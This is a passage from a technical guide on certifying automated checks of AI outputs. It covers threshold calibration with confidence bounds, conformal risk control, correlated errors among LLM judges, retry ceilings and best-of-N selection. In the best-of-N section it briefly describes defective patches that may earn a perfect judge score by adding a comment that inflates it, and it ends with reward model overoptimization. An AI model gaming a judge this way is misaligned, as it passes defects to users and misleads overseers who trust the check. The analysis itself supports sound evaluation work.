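The team in this example would use 8.5. At 8.0, the observed rate is still below 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be above 5%. If even the strictest threshold fails, the procedure does not certify any threshold.

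The fixed order matters because each test has up to a 5% chance of passing an unsafe threshold. A team that tested 200 thresholds and used any that passed would have many chances to choose an unsafe one. It could compensate by dividing δ by 200, but it would then need 162 accepted outputs without a defect to certify a threshold, instead of 59.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) shows that testing thresholds in a fixed order makes this correction unnecessary. Testing stops at the first failure, so the procedure can go wrong only if it passes the first threshold on the list whose true defect rate is above α, which happens with probability at most δ. This holds even if the defect rate goes up and down along the list. Geifman and El-Yaniv instead use a binary search, which still needs a correction, but a smaller one. With 1,000 labelled outputs, the search takes ten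 steps, so each test must use a δ of 0.5%.

Calibration can fail if the first threshold is too strict. If that threshold accepts only 30 outputs and all are correct, the upper bound on the error rate among accepted outputs is still 9.5%, and the procedure stops. Kotte considers only thresholds that accept at least 20 outputs, which is safe because the rule depends on the scores, not the labels. For a 5% target at 95% confidence, the minimum should be at least 59 outputs.

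*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) measured what happens when the threshold is set without a confidence bound. Two small open models answered questions from CoQA, which contains conversations about short passages, and MedMCQA, which contains medical exam questions. The target was an error rate of 15% among accepted answers, and Lin and Dong repeated the calibration on 100 random splits of the data. The table averages the results over the four pairs of model and dataset.

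| How the threshold was chosen | Error among accepted | Answers accepted | Splits above the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed error at most 15% | 16.5% | 61% | 66% |
| Exact binomial bound | 12.1% | 45% | 2% |
| Hoeffding bound | 10.6% | 39% | Under 1% |

Without a bound, two-thirds of calibrations missed the target, because choosing the most lenient threshold that looks safe tends to favor one where the sample happened to contain too few errors.

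### How many labels a certificate needs

If the gate accepts n calibration outputs and none is defective, the exact bound meets the target when (1 − α)^n ≤ δ. For a 5% target at 95% confidence (α = δ = 0.05), n must be at least 59, close to the 60 that the rule of three gives. If one of the accepted outputs is defective, n must be at least 93, and if two are, at least 124.

Many papers instead use Hoeffding's inequality, which adds a margin to the observed rate. In Kotte's version, the margin is √(ln(2/δ) / 2n). If none of the accepted outputs is defective, it takes 738 of them to bring the margin down to 5%, 12.5 times as many as the exact bound requires. The margin is this wide because it does not depend on the observed rate. It allows for the variation of a rate near 50%, although rates near zero vary much less.

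Kotte tests two further bounds. One, the empirical Bernstein bound, uses the sample variance. The other is a betting test that starts with a stake of 1, bet on the defect rate being below the target. The stake grows with each correct output and shrinks with each defective one, and the threshold passes if the stake reaches 1/δ. The formulas give these minimum numbers of accepted outputs when none is defective and δ is 5%.

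| Bound | 5% target | 1% target |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 59 | 299 |
| Betting test | 123 | 602 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 174 | 862 |
| Hoeffding | 738 | 18,445 |

The exact bound works only when each output is either correct or defective. The other bounds also handle partial errors, such as the share of a form's fields that a model extracts wrongly. For a gate with yes-or-no labels, there is little reason to use anything but the exact bound.

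### Conformal risk control

The procedure above limits how often a calibration produces an unsafe threshold. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that limits only the average error over all possible calibration samples, and so needs fewer labels.

It suits the false-accept rate well. The team collects m defective outputs and picks the lowest threshold at which

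(number accepted + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 counts the next defective output as accepted. For a 5% target, 19 defective outputs are enough if the threshold is just above all their scores, because 1/20 is 5%. But 5% is the average false-accept rate over many calibrations. If no scores are tied, any one team's rate exceeds 5% with probability 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. With 59 defective outputs and a threshold just above all their scores, that probability falls to 5%.

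The proof starts with a hypothetical case in which the team already has the next output and its label, and picks the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all m + 1 outputs is at most α. Any of the m + 1 outputs was equally likely to come last, so the expected loss on the last one is also at most α. In practice, the team doesn't have that label, so the method uses the largest possible loss for the next output, which makes the threshold at least as strict as the hypothetical one. The guarantee still holds if the loss is monotone, meaning that a stricter threshold never increases it.

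The false-accept rate meets this condition because raising the threshold can only turn accepted defects into rejected ones. The outgoing defect rate does not meet it, because a higher threshold can also reject correct outputs. If a gate accepts 100 outputs, of which 5 are defective, and a higher threshold rejects 10 of the correct ones and none of the defective ones, the outgoing defect rate rises from 5% to 5.6%.

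*Conformal Risk Control* proves that without a monotone loss, the method's expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, explain this with an artificial check whose errors at different thresholds are unrelated. Suppose the true loss is 10% at each of 100 thresholds, the target is 5%, and the team has 60 labels. Each threshold looks safe about 5% of the time, but at least one of the 100 looks safe more than 99% of the time, and the method may pick it. The risk is smaller with real checks because neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same outputs.

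Three papers from 2026 offer repairs. Aldirawi and colleagues prove that, if the strictest threshold is safe, the expected loss exceeds the target by at most roughly √(ln(2m) / 2n), where m is now the number of thresholds and n the number of labels. Subtracting the exact margin from the target restores the guarantee, as long as the strictest threshold also meets the lower target. With 100 thresholds, the margin is 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 labels and 1.8 points for 10,000, so a team with a 5% target and 1,000 labels can't use this repair. Aldirawi and colleagues also show that the method's excess is of this order in some cases, so a better proof wouldn't reduce the margin much.

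In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026), Angelopoulos bases the correction on how much the result changes when one example is left out. With 1,000 calibration images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the estimated correction was only 0.6 points. Applying it to the threshold raised accuracy from just below the 90% target to just above it. The correction is an estimate from resampled data, and Angelopoulos doesn't prove that it is always large enough.

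Lin and Dong require the chosen threshold and every stricter one to look safe, and add a small margin. In the experiment above, their method accepted 52% of answers, more than the exact bound did, but exceeded the target in 10% of splits. Its guarantee holds only as the sample size approaches infinity. On CoQA, it exceeded the target in 26% of splits with 100 labels and 12% with 1,500.

In experiments by Angelopoulos and by Lin and Dong, their methods were less conservative than a high-probability bound. But none of the three repairs limits the probability that a single calibration misses the target, so the fixed-order test, which needs no monotone loss, is probably better for a team that calibrates once and relies on the result for months.

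### When no useful threshold meets the target

If the generator's defect rate d is above the target, the gate has to reject a minimum share of outputs however good its score is. Suppose the gate accepts a share A of outputs, and at most α of those are defective. Even if everything it rejects is defective, d can be at most αA + (1 − A). Rearranging gives Kotte's lower limit:

share rejected ≥ (d − α) / (1 − α)

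To meet a 5% target, the gate must reject at least 26% of the easier batch and 79% of the harder one, even with more labels or a better bound.

A real score also has to separate correct outputs from defective ones well enough. By the formula in the first section, a gate meets the target only if the share of correct outputs that pass, divided by the share of defective outputs that pass, is at least

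d(1 − α) / [(1 − d)α]

To meet a 5% target, this ratio must be at least about 8 on the easier batch and 76 on the harder one. The judge's ratio is 50 at a threshold of 9, so it can meet the target on the easier batch but not on the harder one.

Kotte tried to certify 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets of up to 20% and a δ of 10%. The six models had 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. The Hoeffding bound certified 51 combinations, the Bernstein bound 72 and the betting test 80. No certified threshold exceeded its target on the test data, and in five repetitions only 1 of the betting test's 409 certificates did. Most failures to certify came from high error rates. On one set of factual questions the models were wrong about 80% of the time, and nothing could be certified even with a 20% target. On a data-extraction task with 3% errors, the gate could accept everything.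 Newer models make fewer errors on such tasks, so more combinations should now be feasible.

A score can also fail because wrong outputs get the best possible value. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) studies semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. Many of Qwen3 4B's trivia answers, some right and some wrong, had an entropy of zero, so no threshold could separate them. On biomedical questions, another model's entropy-based scores couldn't bring errors below 15% without rejecting nearly everything, and thresholds tuned to stricter targets missed them by a wide margin. Phillips and colleagues used no confidence bound, so sampling error may explain part of the miss. Adding a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations usually helped.

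Ties cause the same problem when a team limits false rejects instead. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) used 100 valid solutions to problems from the Putnam mathematics competition to set a threshold that should reject at most 5% of valid solutions, with 90% confidence. The simplest score was the number of votes to reject a solution, out of 16. At least two valid solutions received all 16 votes, so the only permitted threshold rejected nothing, and all 58 wrong solutions in the test passed. A second method had the model propose specific errors and then vote 16 times on each. It accepted 13 of the 58 wrong solutions, a false-accept rate of 22%, and rejected 2 of 50 valid ones.

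### When future outputs differ from the calibration sample

All these guarantees assume that future outputs come from the same source as the calibration sample. A change in d, the share of outputs that are defective, can alone invalidate a guarantee on the outgoing defect rate. With the judge's threshold at 9, for example, under 1% of accepted patches are defective on the easier batch and 7% on the harder one. A guarantee on the false-accept rate would still hold as long as the defects stayed equally easy to catch, and the team could then recalculate the outgoing defect rate from the new d.

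Other changes can break both kinds of certificate. A stronger generator, a new prompt or a new type of task may produce mistakes that score higher. An update to the judge changes the scores. Selecting outputs by their score before they reach the gate, or training the generator on that score, also makes the calibration sample unrepresentative. Even without these changes, the guarantee covers only the average over accepted outputs, so the defect rate for one type of task can be much higher than the certified rate.

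Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another. In 14 of 16 transfers, the error rate among accepted outputs exceeded the 10% target. This was a severe test because the models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the examples in the new datasets. When Kotte made a single dataset gradually harder by repeating its high-risk examples up to three times as often, the share of cases that exceeded the target rose from 8% to 56%.

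Adjusting the threshold as errors were found didn't help with the transfers, and 14 of 16 still missed the target. But the update rule as printed lowers the threshold after too many errors, which makes the gate accept more. If the experiments used that rule, their results are weak evidence against adjusting thresholds in general.

Kotte also proves, more generally, that if a team learns the truth only about accepted outputs, no method that ever accepts anything can guarantee the target under arbitrary changes. Such a method has to accept some outputs before it can find out that they have become worse. A monitor that also received labels for rejected outputs, and accepted only when it had enough evidence, met the target in all 16 transfers. It accepted 65% to 97% of outputs on tasks where the target was achievable. But someone has to check the rejected outputs to produce those labels, which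 removes much of the saving from having a gate.

If a team knows how the mix of outputs has changed, it can reweight the calibration sample. For example, if one kind of task has become twice as common, each labelled output of that kind counts double. Aldirawi and colleagues show that their margin grows in proportion to the largest weight, so a team whose largest weight is 5 needs about 25 times as many labels to keep the same margin.

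## Combining several checks

Adding another check to a gate can reduce false accepts without making any single check stricter. How much it helps depends on the rule for combining the verdicts and on how often the checks make the same mistakes.

### All, any or most

A gate can accept an output if all checks pass it, if at least one does, or if most do. Suppose each check has false-accept and false-reject rates of 10%, and the checks err independently. Two checks both accept a defective output with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. They both accept a correct one with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so a gate that requires both rejects 19% of correct outputs. The last column uses the earlier batch, in which 80% of patches are defective.

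| Rule, independent errors | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Outgoing defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 10% | 10% | 31% |
| Both of two must pass | 1% | 19% | 4.7% |
| Either of two may pass | 19% | 1% | 43% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 10% |

*HALLMARK* compares the same three rules using real citation lookups in three databases. Requiring all three databases to confirm a citation wrongly rejected 72.9% of valid citations and accepted 16.5% of invented ones. Requiring confirmation from any one database gave 4.9% false rejects and 74.9% false accepts, while the majority rule gave 20.1% false rejects and 58.3% false accepts. The exact rates are specific to this setup, but the rules rank in the order expected from the arithmetic.

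A majority vote helps only if most checks are right about most outputs. Suppose a judge finds the error in a flawed proof only 30% of the time and rejects 2% of correct proofs. If it reads each proof five times and its errors are independent, a majority vote accepts 84% of flawed proofs, up from 70% with a single reading. If the judge instead rejects a proof when it finds an error in any of the five readings, it accepts 17% of flawed proofs and rejects about 10% of correct ones.

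*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) found that when models checked proofs, rejecting a proof if any check reported an error improved verification, while majority voting was "basically ineffective". The paper's explanation is that models often miss real errors but rarely report false ones.

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), prompts tuned to find errors wrongly rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. If three prompts each had that highest rejection rate, erred independently, and all had to accept a proof for it to pass, only about a quarter of correct proofs would pass. The researchers therefore ran another search for a set of prompts that would accept correct proofs as well as find errors.

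A team also has to decide how to count missing verdicts. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) combined 14 LLM judges that leaned towards accepting outputs. With a simple majority, the largest error on any of six generators was 14.8%, compared with 17.6% for the worst single judge. Reducing the share of missing verdicts from 9.7% to 3.5% cut that error to 4.8%. *Beyond Consensus* recommends a minority veto, which rejects an output once a set number of judges reject it, partly because missing verdicts affect it less. With 14 complete verdicts, a veto by five judges is equivalent to requiring ten to accept. The two rules differ only when verdicts are missing, because a judge that crashes counts against the output only if ten acceptances are required.

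### When two checks make the same mistake

Take a random defective output and let A be 1 if one check accepts it and 0 otherwise. Let B be the same for the other check. The averages of A and B are the two false-accept rates, f₁ and f₂. The covariance of A and B is P(both accept) − f₁f₂, and their correlation ρ is that covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, √(f₁(1 − f₁)) and √(f₂(1 − f₂)). Rearranging gives

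P(both accept | defective) = f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂))

When both rates equal f, this simplifies to f² + ρf(1 − f). With f = 10% and ρ = 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, compared with 1% for independent checks. The same formula covers false rejects, with the correlation calculated over correct outputs. The next table assumes that this correlation is also 0.5.

| Rule, errors correlated at 0.5 | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Outgoing defect rate |
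|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 10% | 10% | 31% |
| Both of two must pass | 5.5% | 14.5% | 20% |
| Either of two may pass | 14.5% | 5.5% | 38% |
| Majority of three | about 9% | about 9% | 28% |

The pairwise correlation doesn't fully determine the majority result, so that row also depends on the assumption that each output's chance of fooling a check follows a beta distribution.

Dividing the formula by f gives f + ρ(1 − f), the share of one check's false accepts that the other also accepts. This share can't fall below ρ, however accurate the two checks are. If each check accepts 1% of defects and the correlation is 0.5, both accept about 0.5% of defects, roughly 50 times the 0.01% that multiplying their rates would give.

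The correlation between checks has to be measured on defective outputs alone, because across all outputs two good checks agree simply by telling correct from defective. A team can skip the correlation by running every check on the same labelled defective outputs and counting how many pass the whole gate.

### Why errors correlate

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they can pick up the same misconceptions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. On another set of questions, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected at random.

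Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Using judges from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent.

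*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests that the causes are overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures. But some of that correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because an event that nobody could foresee pushes every model's error in the same direction.

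Some wrong answers are also more convincing than others. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight LLM judges on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. On average, a judge accepted 51% of them. If each judge had accepted answers independently at that rate, about 15% of the answers would have been accepted by six or more judges. The actual share was a third.

### Nine judges and about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 sentence pairs was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39.

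Kohli converts this average correlation into a number of effective votes, using the formula from the labelling section that adjusts for repeated outputs. Nine judges provide 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. Adding judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, but a team would need labeled items to know which judge is best.

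All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors were independent, that rate would be about 0.02%. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than those of individual judges, whose error rates were 28% to 36%, but a system that decided only when all nine agreed would leave two thirds of the items undecided.

Choosing judges from different families made little difference. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

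Some items were ambiguous, so a judge's "error" could be a reasonable reading that most people didn't share. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. On a different task, picking the better of two responses, it had 1.99. The correlations may differ for code review or long answers, which Kohli didn't test.

### When asking more judges lowers precision

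Suppose a gate asks for k verdicts on each output and follows the majority. Write T_k for the share of correct outputs it accepts and F_k for the share of defective ones. As with a single check, precision depends on the ratio T_k / F_k and on how many outputs were correct to begin with, and the vote changes only the ratio. Iyengar shows that k verdicts give lower precision than a single verdict exactly when

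F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

Voting lowers precision when it increases false accepts by a larger factor than true accepts. If true accepts rise by at least the same factor, precision doesn't fall.

In one of Iyengar's examples, 40% of outputs are correct. Of the wrong outputs, 60% are plausible, and a judge has a 75% chance of accepting each of these and a 5% chance of accepting each of the rest. With a single verdict, the false-accept rate is 47%. With a very large number of verdicts, the majority vote accepts all the plausible wrong outputs and none of the other wrong ones, which raises the rate to 60%. If judges always accept the same 90% of correct outputs and always reject the other 10%, voting doesn't change how many correct outputs are accepted, so precision falls from 56% to 50%.

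Suppose instead that every correct output has a 60% chance of passing each time. A large vote accepts all of them, which multiplies true accepts by 1.67. It multiplies false accepts by only 1.28, so precision rises from 46% to 53%.

Iyengar tested the condition on the eight real judges by drawing a judge at random for each verdict. On MATH-500, going from one verdict to nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.052, and the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.026. The judges therefore met the condition, but the harm was small. Nine verdicts lowered precision on 61% of the problems, yet average precision per problem barely changed, so the extra verdicts were mostly wasted.

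On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, combining nine verdicts cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised the rate for correct answers by 7%. Average precision per question rose from 56.9% to 63.8%. A team can check whether its own task behaves the same way by collecting several verdicts on a small labelled sample and comparing the relative changes in the two acceptance rates before paying for a larger panel.

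### Using checks of different kinds

Checks that work in different ways have fewer reasons to fail on the same output. How best to combine a check with others depends partly on whether it tends to accept bad outputs or reject good ones.

Since answer matchers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, a team can send only the rejected answers to a judge and accept those it passes. This works if the judge is strict. With the MATH-500 figures from the section on judges, adding the LLM verifier to the matcher would raise the gate's false-accept rate from zero to about 34%. If the specialised judge that Huang and colleagues tested performed as well here as in their study, the gate would instead accept about 2% of wrong answers and reject only 1.5% of correct ones, down from 10.4% for the matcher alone.

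For code, where tests tend to let defects through, it makes more sense to require both the tests and a judge to pass a patch. The important figure is then the judge's false-accept rate on patches that have already passed the tests. Defects that get past the tests are probably subtler than average, so the judge's overall false-accept rate is likely to be lower than its rate on these patches.

Other models can also solve the problem themselves instead of judging the answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) takes the most common answer from a panel of separately trained models. It finds that this can work better than process reward models, which score each step of a solution, but that the result depends on how much the models' errors differ. Used as a gate, the method accepts a wrong answer only if another model makes the same mistake. If a second model is also wrong on half of the questions the generator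 gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the gate accepts 30% of the generator's wrong answers.

### Weighting the verdicts

A majority vote counts every judge equally, regardless of accuracy. Weights can correct for that, but the evidence on how much they help is mixed. Kohli tested weights based on each judge's measured accuracy, as well as Dawid-Skene, a 1979 method that uses patterns of agreement between judges to estimate each one's error rates without labels. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Weights based on correlations between the judges' errors closed 21% on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority vote on another.

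CARE (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026), which models the causes of the correlation, has had better results. It assumes that each judge's score reflects both the quality of the output and hidden factors, such as the output's length, that sway several judges at once. It separates direct links between pairs of judges from factors that all the judges share, then treats the strongest shared factor as quality and weights the judges accordingly. CARE needs no labels, but it could treat length as quality if the judges' scores depended more on length.

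Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with panels of 11 to 20 small models. It had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical ratings, with error up to 26.8% lower than that of a majority vote. On six datasets with yes-or-no or preference labels, one version of CARE beat both majority voting and simple averaging on all six, while the other did worse than majority voting on three.

CARE also reduced false accepts on six meaningless answers, such as a semicolon or the words "Thought process:". Majority voting accepted these 44% to 67% of the time. CARE cut the rate to zero for two of them but still accepted the other four 37% to 50% of the time.

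*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, which combines many weak verifiers to choose among a generator's answers. The paper used 33 reward models and LLM judges. Weaver turns each score into a yes or no and drops verifiers that give nearly everything the same verdict. It then estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often they agree, and combines their votes with Bayes' rule. It needs labels for only about 1% of the questions, to set thresholds and estimate how many answers are correct.

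Choosing from 100 answers per question on four benchmarks, Weaver picked a correct one 87.7% of the time. Picking the most common answer was correct 72.2% of the time, and using an unweighted average of ten leading reward models was correct 69.1% of the time. Much of the gain on GPQA came from dropping poor verifiers, which raised accuracy from 52.0% to 72.7%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues probably gained more from weighting than Kohli did because their verifiers differed in accuracy by up to 37.5 percentage points, while Kohli's nine judges were all about equally accurate.

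Weaver's formula assumes that verifiers err independently given whether the answer is correct. When they don't, the formula counts shared mistakes as separate evidence, and its scores become overconfident. With the two checks from the start of this section, a pass from both multiplies the odds that an output is correct by 81 if their errors are independent, but by only about 16 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. A team should check Weaver's scores against labels before treating them as probabilities.

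The GPQA result may also be hard to reproduce. Iyengar took the scores that Weaver's developers had released and chose the highest-scoring answer to each question. These answers were correct 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, but only about 43% of the time on GPQA. Using a single judge's verdict did better on GPQA, at 46% to 49%, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 42.9% for taking the generator's first answer.

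## Retrying until an output passes, and moving to a stronger generator

When a gate rejects an output, the obvious next step is to ask the generator for another. With enough tries, one almost always passes, and how often that output is correct then depends on the gate's precision.

### The ceiling on retries

Write p for the chance that a single try solves the task, with f and r again the false-accept and false-reject rates. A try is correct and accepted with probability a = p(1 − r). The check accepts it, correct or not, with probability s = a + (1 − p)f. If the system submits the first output that passes, it submits a correct one on try k only after k − 1 rejections, which have probability (1 − s)^(k − 1). Adding up over N tries gives

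P(correct output submitted) = a[1 + (1 − s) + … + (1 − s)^(N − 1)] = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

The factor 1 − (1 − s)^N is the chance that at least one output passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. The factor a/s is the check's precision on the task, which doesn't depend on N. Iyengar proves that the formula also holds when the system draws all N outputs at once and picks at random among those that pass.

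In the first section's example, the agent solves the task 20% of the time and both error rates are 10%, so a = 0.18 and s = 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26.

| Tries allowed | Submits a correct patch | Submits a defective patch | Submits nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 8% | 74% |
| 3 | 41% | 18% | 41% |
| 5 | 54% | 24% | 22% |
| 10 | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Unlimited | 69% | 31% | 0% |

With few tries, false accepts lower the success rate only slightly. Retrying with a check that accepted no defective patches but still rejected 10% of correct ones would succeed 45% of the time with three tries, compared with 41% here. With ten tries, it would succeed 86% of the time, compared with 66%.

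Halving the false-accept rate to 5% would raise the ceiling from 69% to 82%, while removing every false reject would raise it only to 71%. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, who set out the ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, treat false rejects as the smaller problem because the system can try again. But unless the false-accept rate is zero, every extra try is another chance of a false accept. If the false-reject rate were 50% and the false-accept rate stayed at 10%, the ceiling in the example would fall to 56%.

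*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the average number of tries before an output passes is 1/s, or about 3.8 in the example. It also gives the shortfall from perfect success as (1 − p)(1 − pJ/s), where J is Youden's J. In the example this is 0.8 × (1 − 0.16/0.26), or 31%. The shortfall is linear in J only if s stays the same, so two checks with the same J can have different ceilings.

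### When some tasks are harder than others

So far every try has had the same 20% chance of success. Suppose instead that each try has a 38% chance on half of the tasks and a 2% chance on the other half. The average is still 20%, so the results with a single try don't change. But the ceiling is now 85% on the easier tasks and 16% on the harder ones, an average of 50% instead of 69%. With ten tries, the system submits a correct patch 48% of the time instead of 66%.

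The average falls because precision rises steeply with p when p is small and then levels off. Making some tasks easier therefore raises precision by less than making others harder lowers it. This happens with any check that accepts correct outputs more often than defective ones.

The outgoing defect rate now also depends on the number of tries. It rises from 31% with one try to 44% with ten, because easier tasks soon get a patch that passes, while retries on harder tasks produce more defective patches that the check may wrongly accept. A defect rate measured on first attempts therefore understates the rate for a system that retries.

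Real tasks can vary even more than this. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, at least one of ten tries would be correct on 96% of them, but the actual figure is 61% because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Using another model for some of the tries helps less than it would if the models failed independently, because they tend to fail on the same problems. Mixing in Gemma-7B added 1.6 percentage points instead of about 5.

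### When another try does more harm than good

A rejection is evidence that a task is hard. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* illustrates this with a simple model fitted to Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy, with a solve rate of 87%, and 42% are hard, with a solve rate of 13%. The tests accept all correct programs and 25% of wrong ones. These assumptions give the following chances for each try when the tests have rejected all earlier ones.

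| Try | Chance that the task is easy | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 56% | 11% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 17% | 26% | 19% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 21% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 13% | 22% | 0.6 |

Even if computing is free, another try is worthwhile only when the ratio in the last column is greater than the harm from a wrong program divided by the benefit from a correct one. The system should stop after two tries if the harm equals the benefit, and after one if the harm is three times the benefit. If the harm is ten times the benefit, the system shouldn't use this generator at all.

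Stroebl and colleagues found a similar pattern in real outputs. They generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task with each model, used the original tests as the check and treated a much larger test suite as the oracle. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. With more tries, the share of wrong submissions rose sharply for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for Code Llama, so many more tries were worthwhile with Code Llama when the penalty was small.

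A weak model can't catch up with a strong one by retrying if the strong model's accuracy on a single try is higher than the weak model's precision after the check. By that standard, several of the weaker models in the study could not match one try from GPT-4o, however many programs they wrote. The wrong programs that passed were also worse in other ways, such as ignoring the naming style in the instructions. The models are old and the exercises easy by current standards, but the same comparison applies to any pair of models.

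### Submitting the top-scored output

When a check gives each output a score, a system can generate N outputs and submit the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-N. Iyengar shows that as N grows, the chance of submitting a correct output approaches the share of correct outputs among those with the very highest scores.

Suppose the judge from the first section scores 1,000 patches for a task that the agent solves 20% of the time. Of the 108 patches that score 9 or more, 100 are correct. Six of the 108 get a perfect 10, but five of those six are defective and may have scored that high because they contain a comment that raises the judge's score. Iyengar's formula for grouped scores gives these results for best-of-N.

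| Patches drawn | Chance that the top-scored patch is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 30 | 82% |
| 100 | 61% |
| Unlimited | 17% |

With ten draws, a perfect 10 appears 6% of the time, so the bad patches do little damage. With 100 draws, one appears 45% of the time and is always selected. A team that labelled 200 patches would expect to see about one perfect 10, so it could easily miss the problem. Accepting the first patch that scores at least 9 avoids most of the harm, because 93% of patches with such scores are correct.

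Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, relate this to the judge's ROC curve. If the curve starts at the origin with slope m, best-of-N approaches a success rate of

pm / (pm + 1 − p)

If outputs are retried until one reaches a threshold, precision approaches the same limit as the threshold rises. The slope m is the ratio of true accepts to false accepts at the strictest thresholds, so applying the precision formula to the far left of the curve gives this limit.

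Results with a few draws depend on other parts of the curve. With two draws, both outputs are correct with probability p², and exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1 − p). When exactly one is correct, the judge picks it with a probability equal to the AUROC, the area under the curve. On a task with a 20% solve rate, best-of-two therefore succeeds 33% of the time with either of two judges whose AUROC is 0.91. Their success rates can still differ widely as the number of draws grows. If one judge has a slope of 50 at the origin, its success rate approaches 93%. If the other can't distinguish 18% of the defective outputs from the correct ones, its slope is 1/0.18, or about 5.6, and its success rate approaches 58%.

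Dorner and colleagues prove that results from a few draws can't in general predict the limit as the number of draws grows. They saw this on one school mathematics question, where several judges gave almost identical results with up to three draws and then diverged. A team that plans to draw 100 outputs therefore has to measure the judge at the thresholds that matter for 100 draws.

They also prove that when outputs are either right or wrong, drawing more of them can make best-of-N worse only if the ROC curve is non-concave, meaning that it gets steeper somewhere from left to right. The judge with the misleading perfect 10s has such a curve. If the curve is concave, a threshold does at least as well as best-of-N for the same average number of draws, and the difference disappears as that number grows. Real judges may not have concave curves. On coding agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified,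 Iyengar found that taking the top-scored patch beat every threshold tested when there were two or more patches to choose from.

### Overoptimising a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this decline in reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), before most of the work on retries. They could not afford nearly as many human quality judgements as they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model as the oracle. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and used those to select outputs. As selection became stronger, the gold score rose at first and then fell.

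They measured the strength of selection by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of submitted outputs has moved from the generator's original one. For best-of-N it equals ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.4 for ten draws and 5.9 for 1,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and setting the original generator's average gold score to zero, they found that these formulas fit the average gold score:

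best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and differ between the two formulas. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 draws. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data from up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

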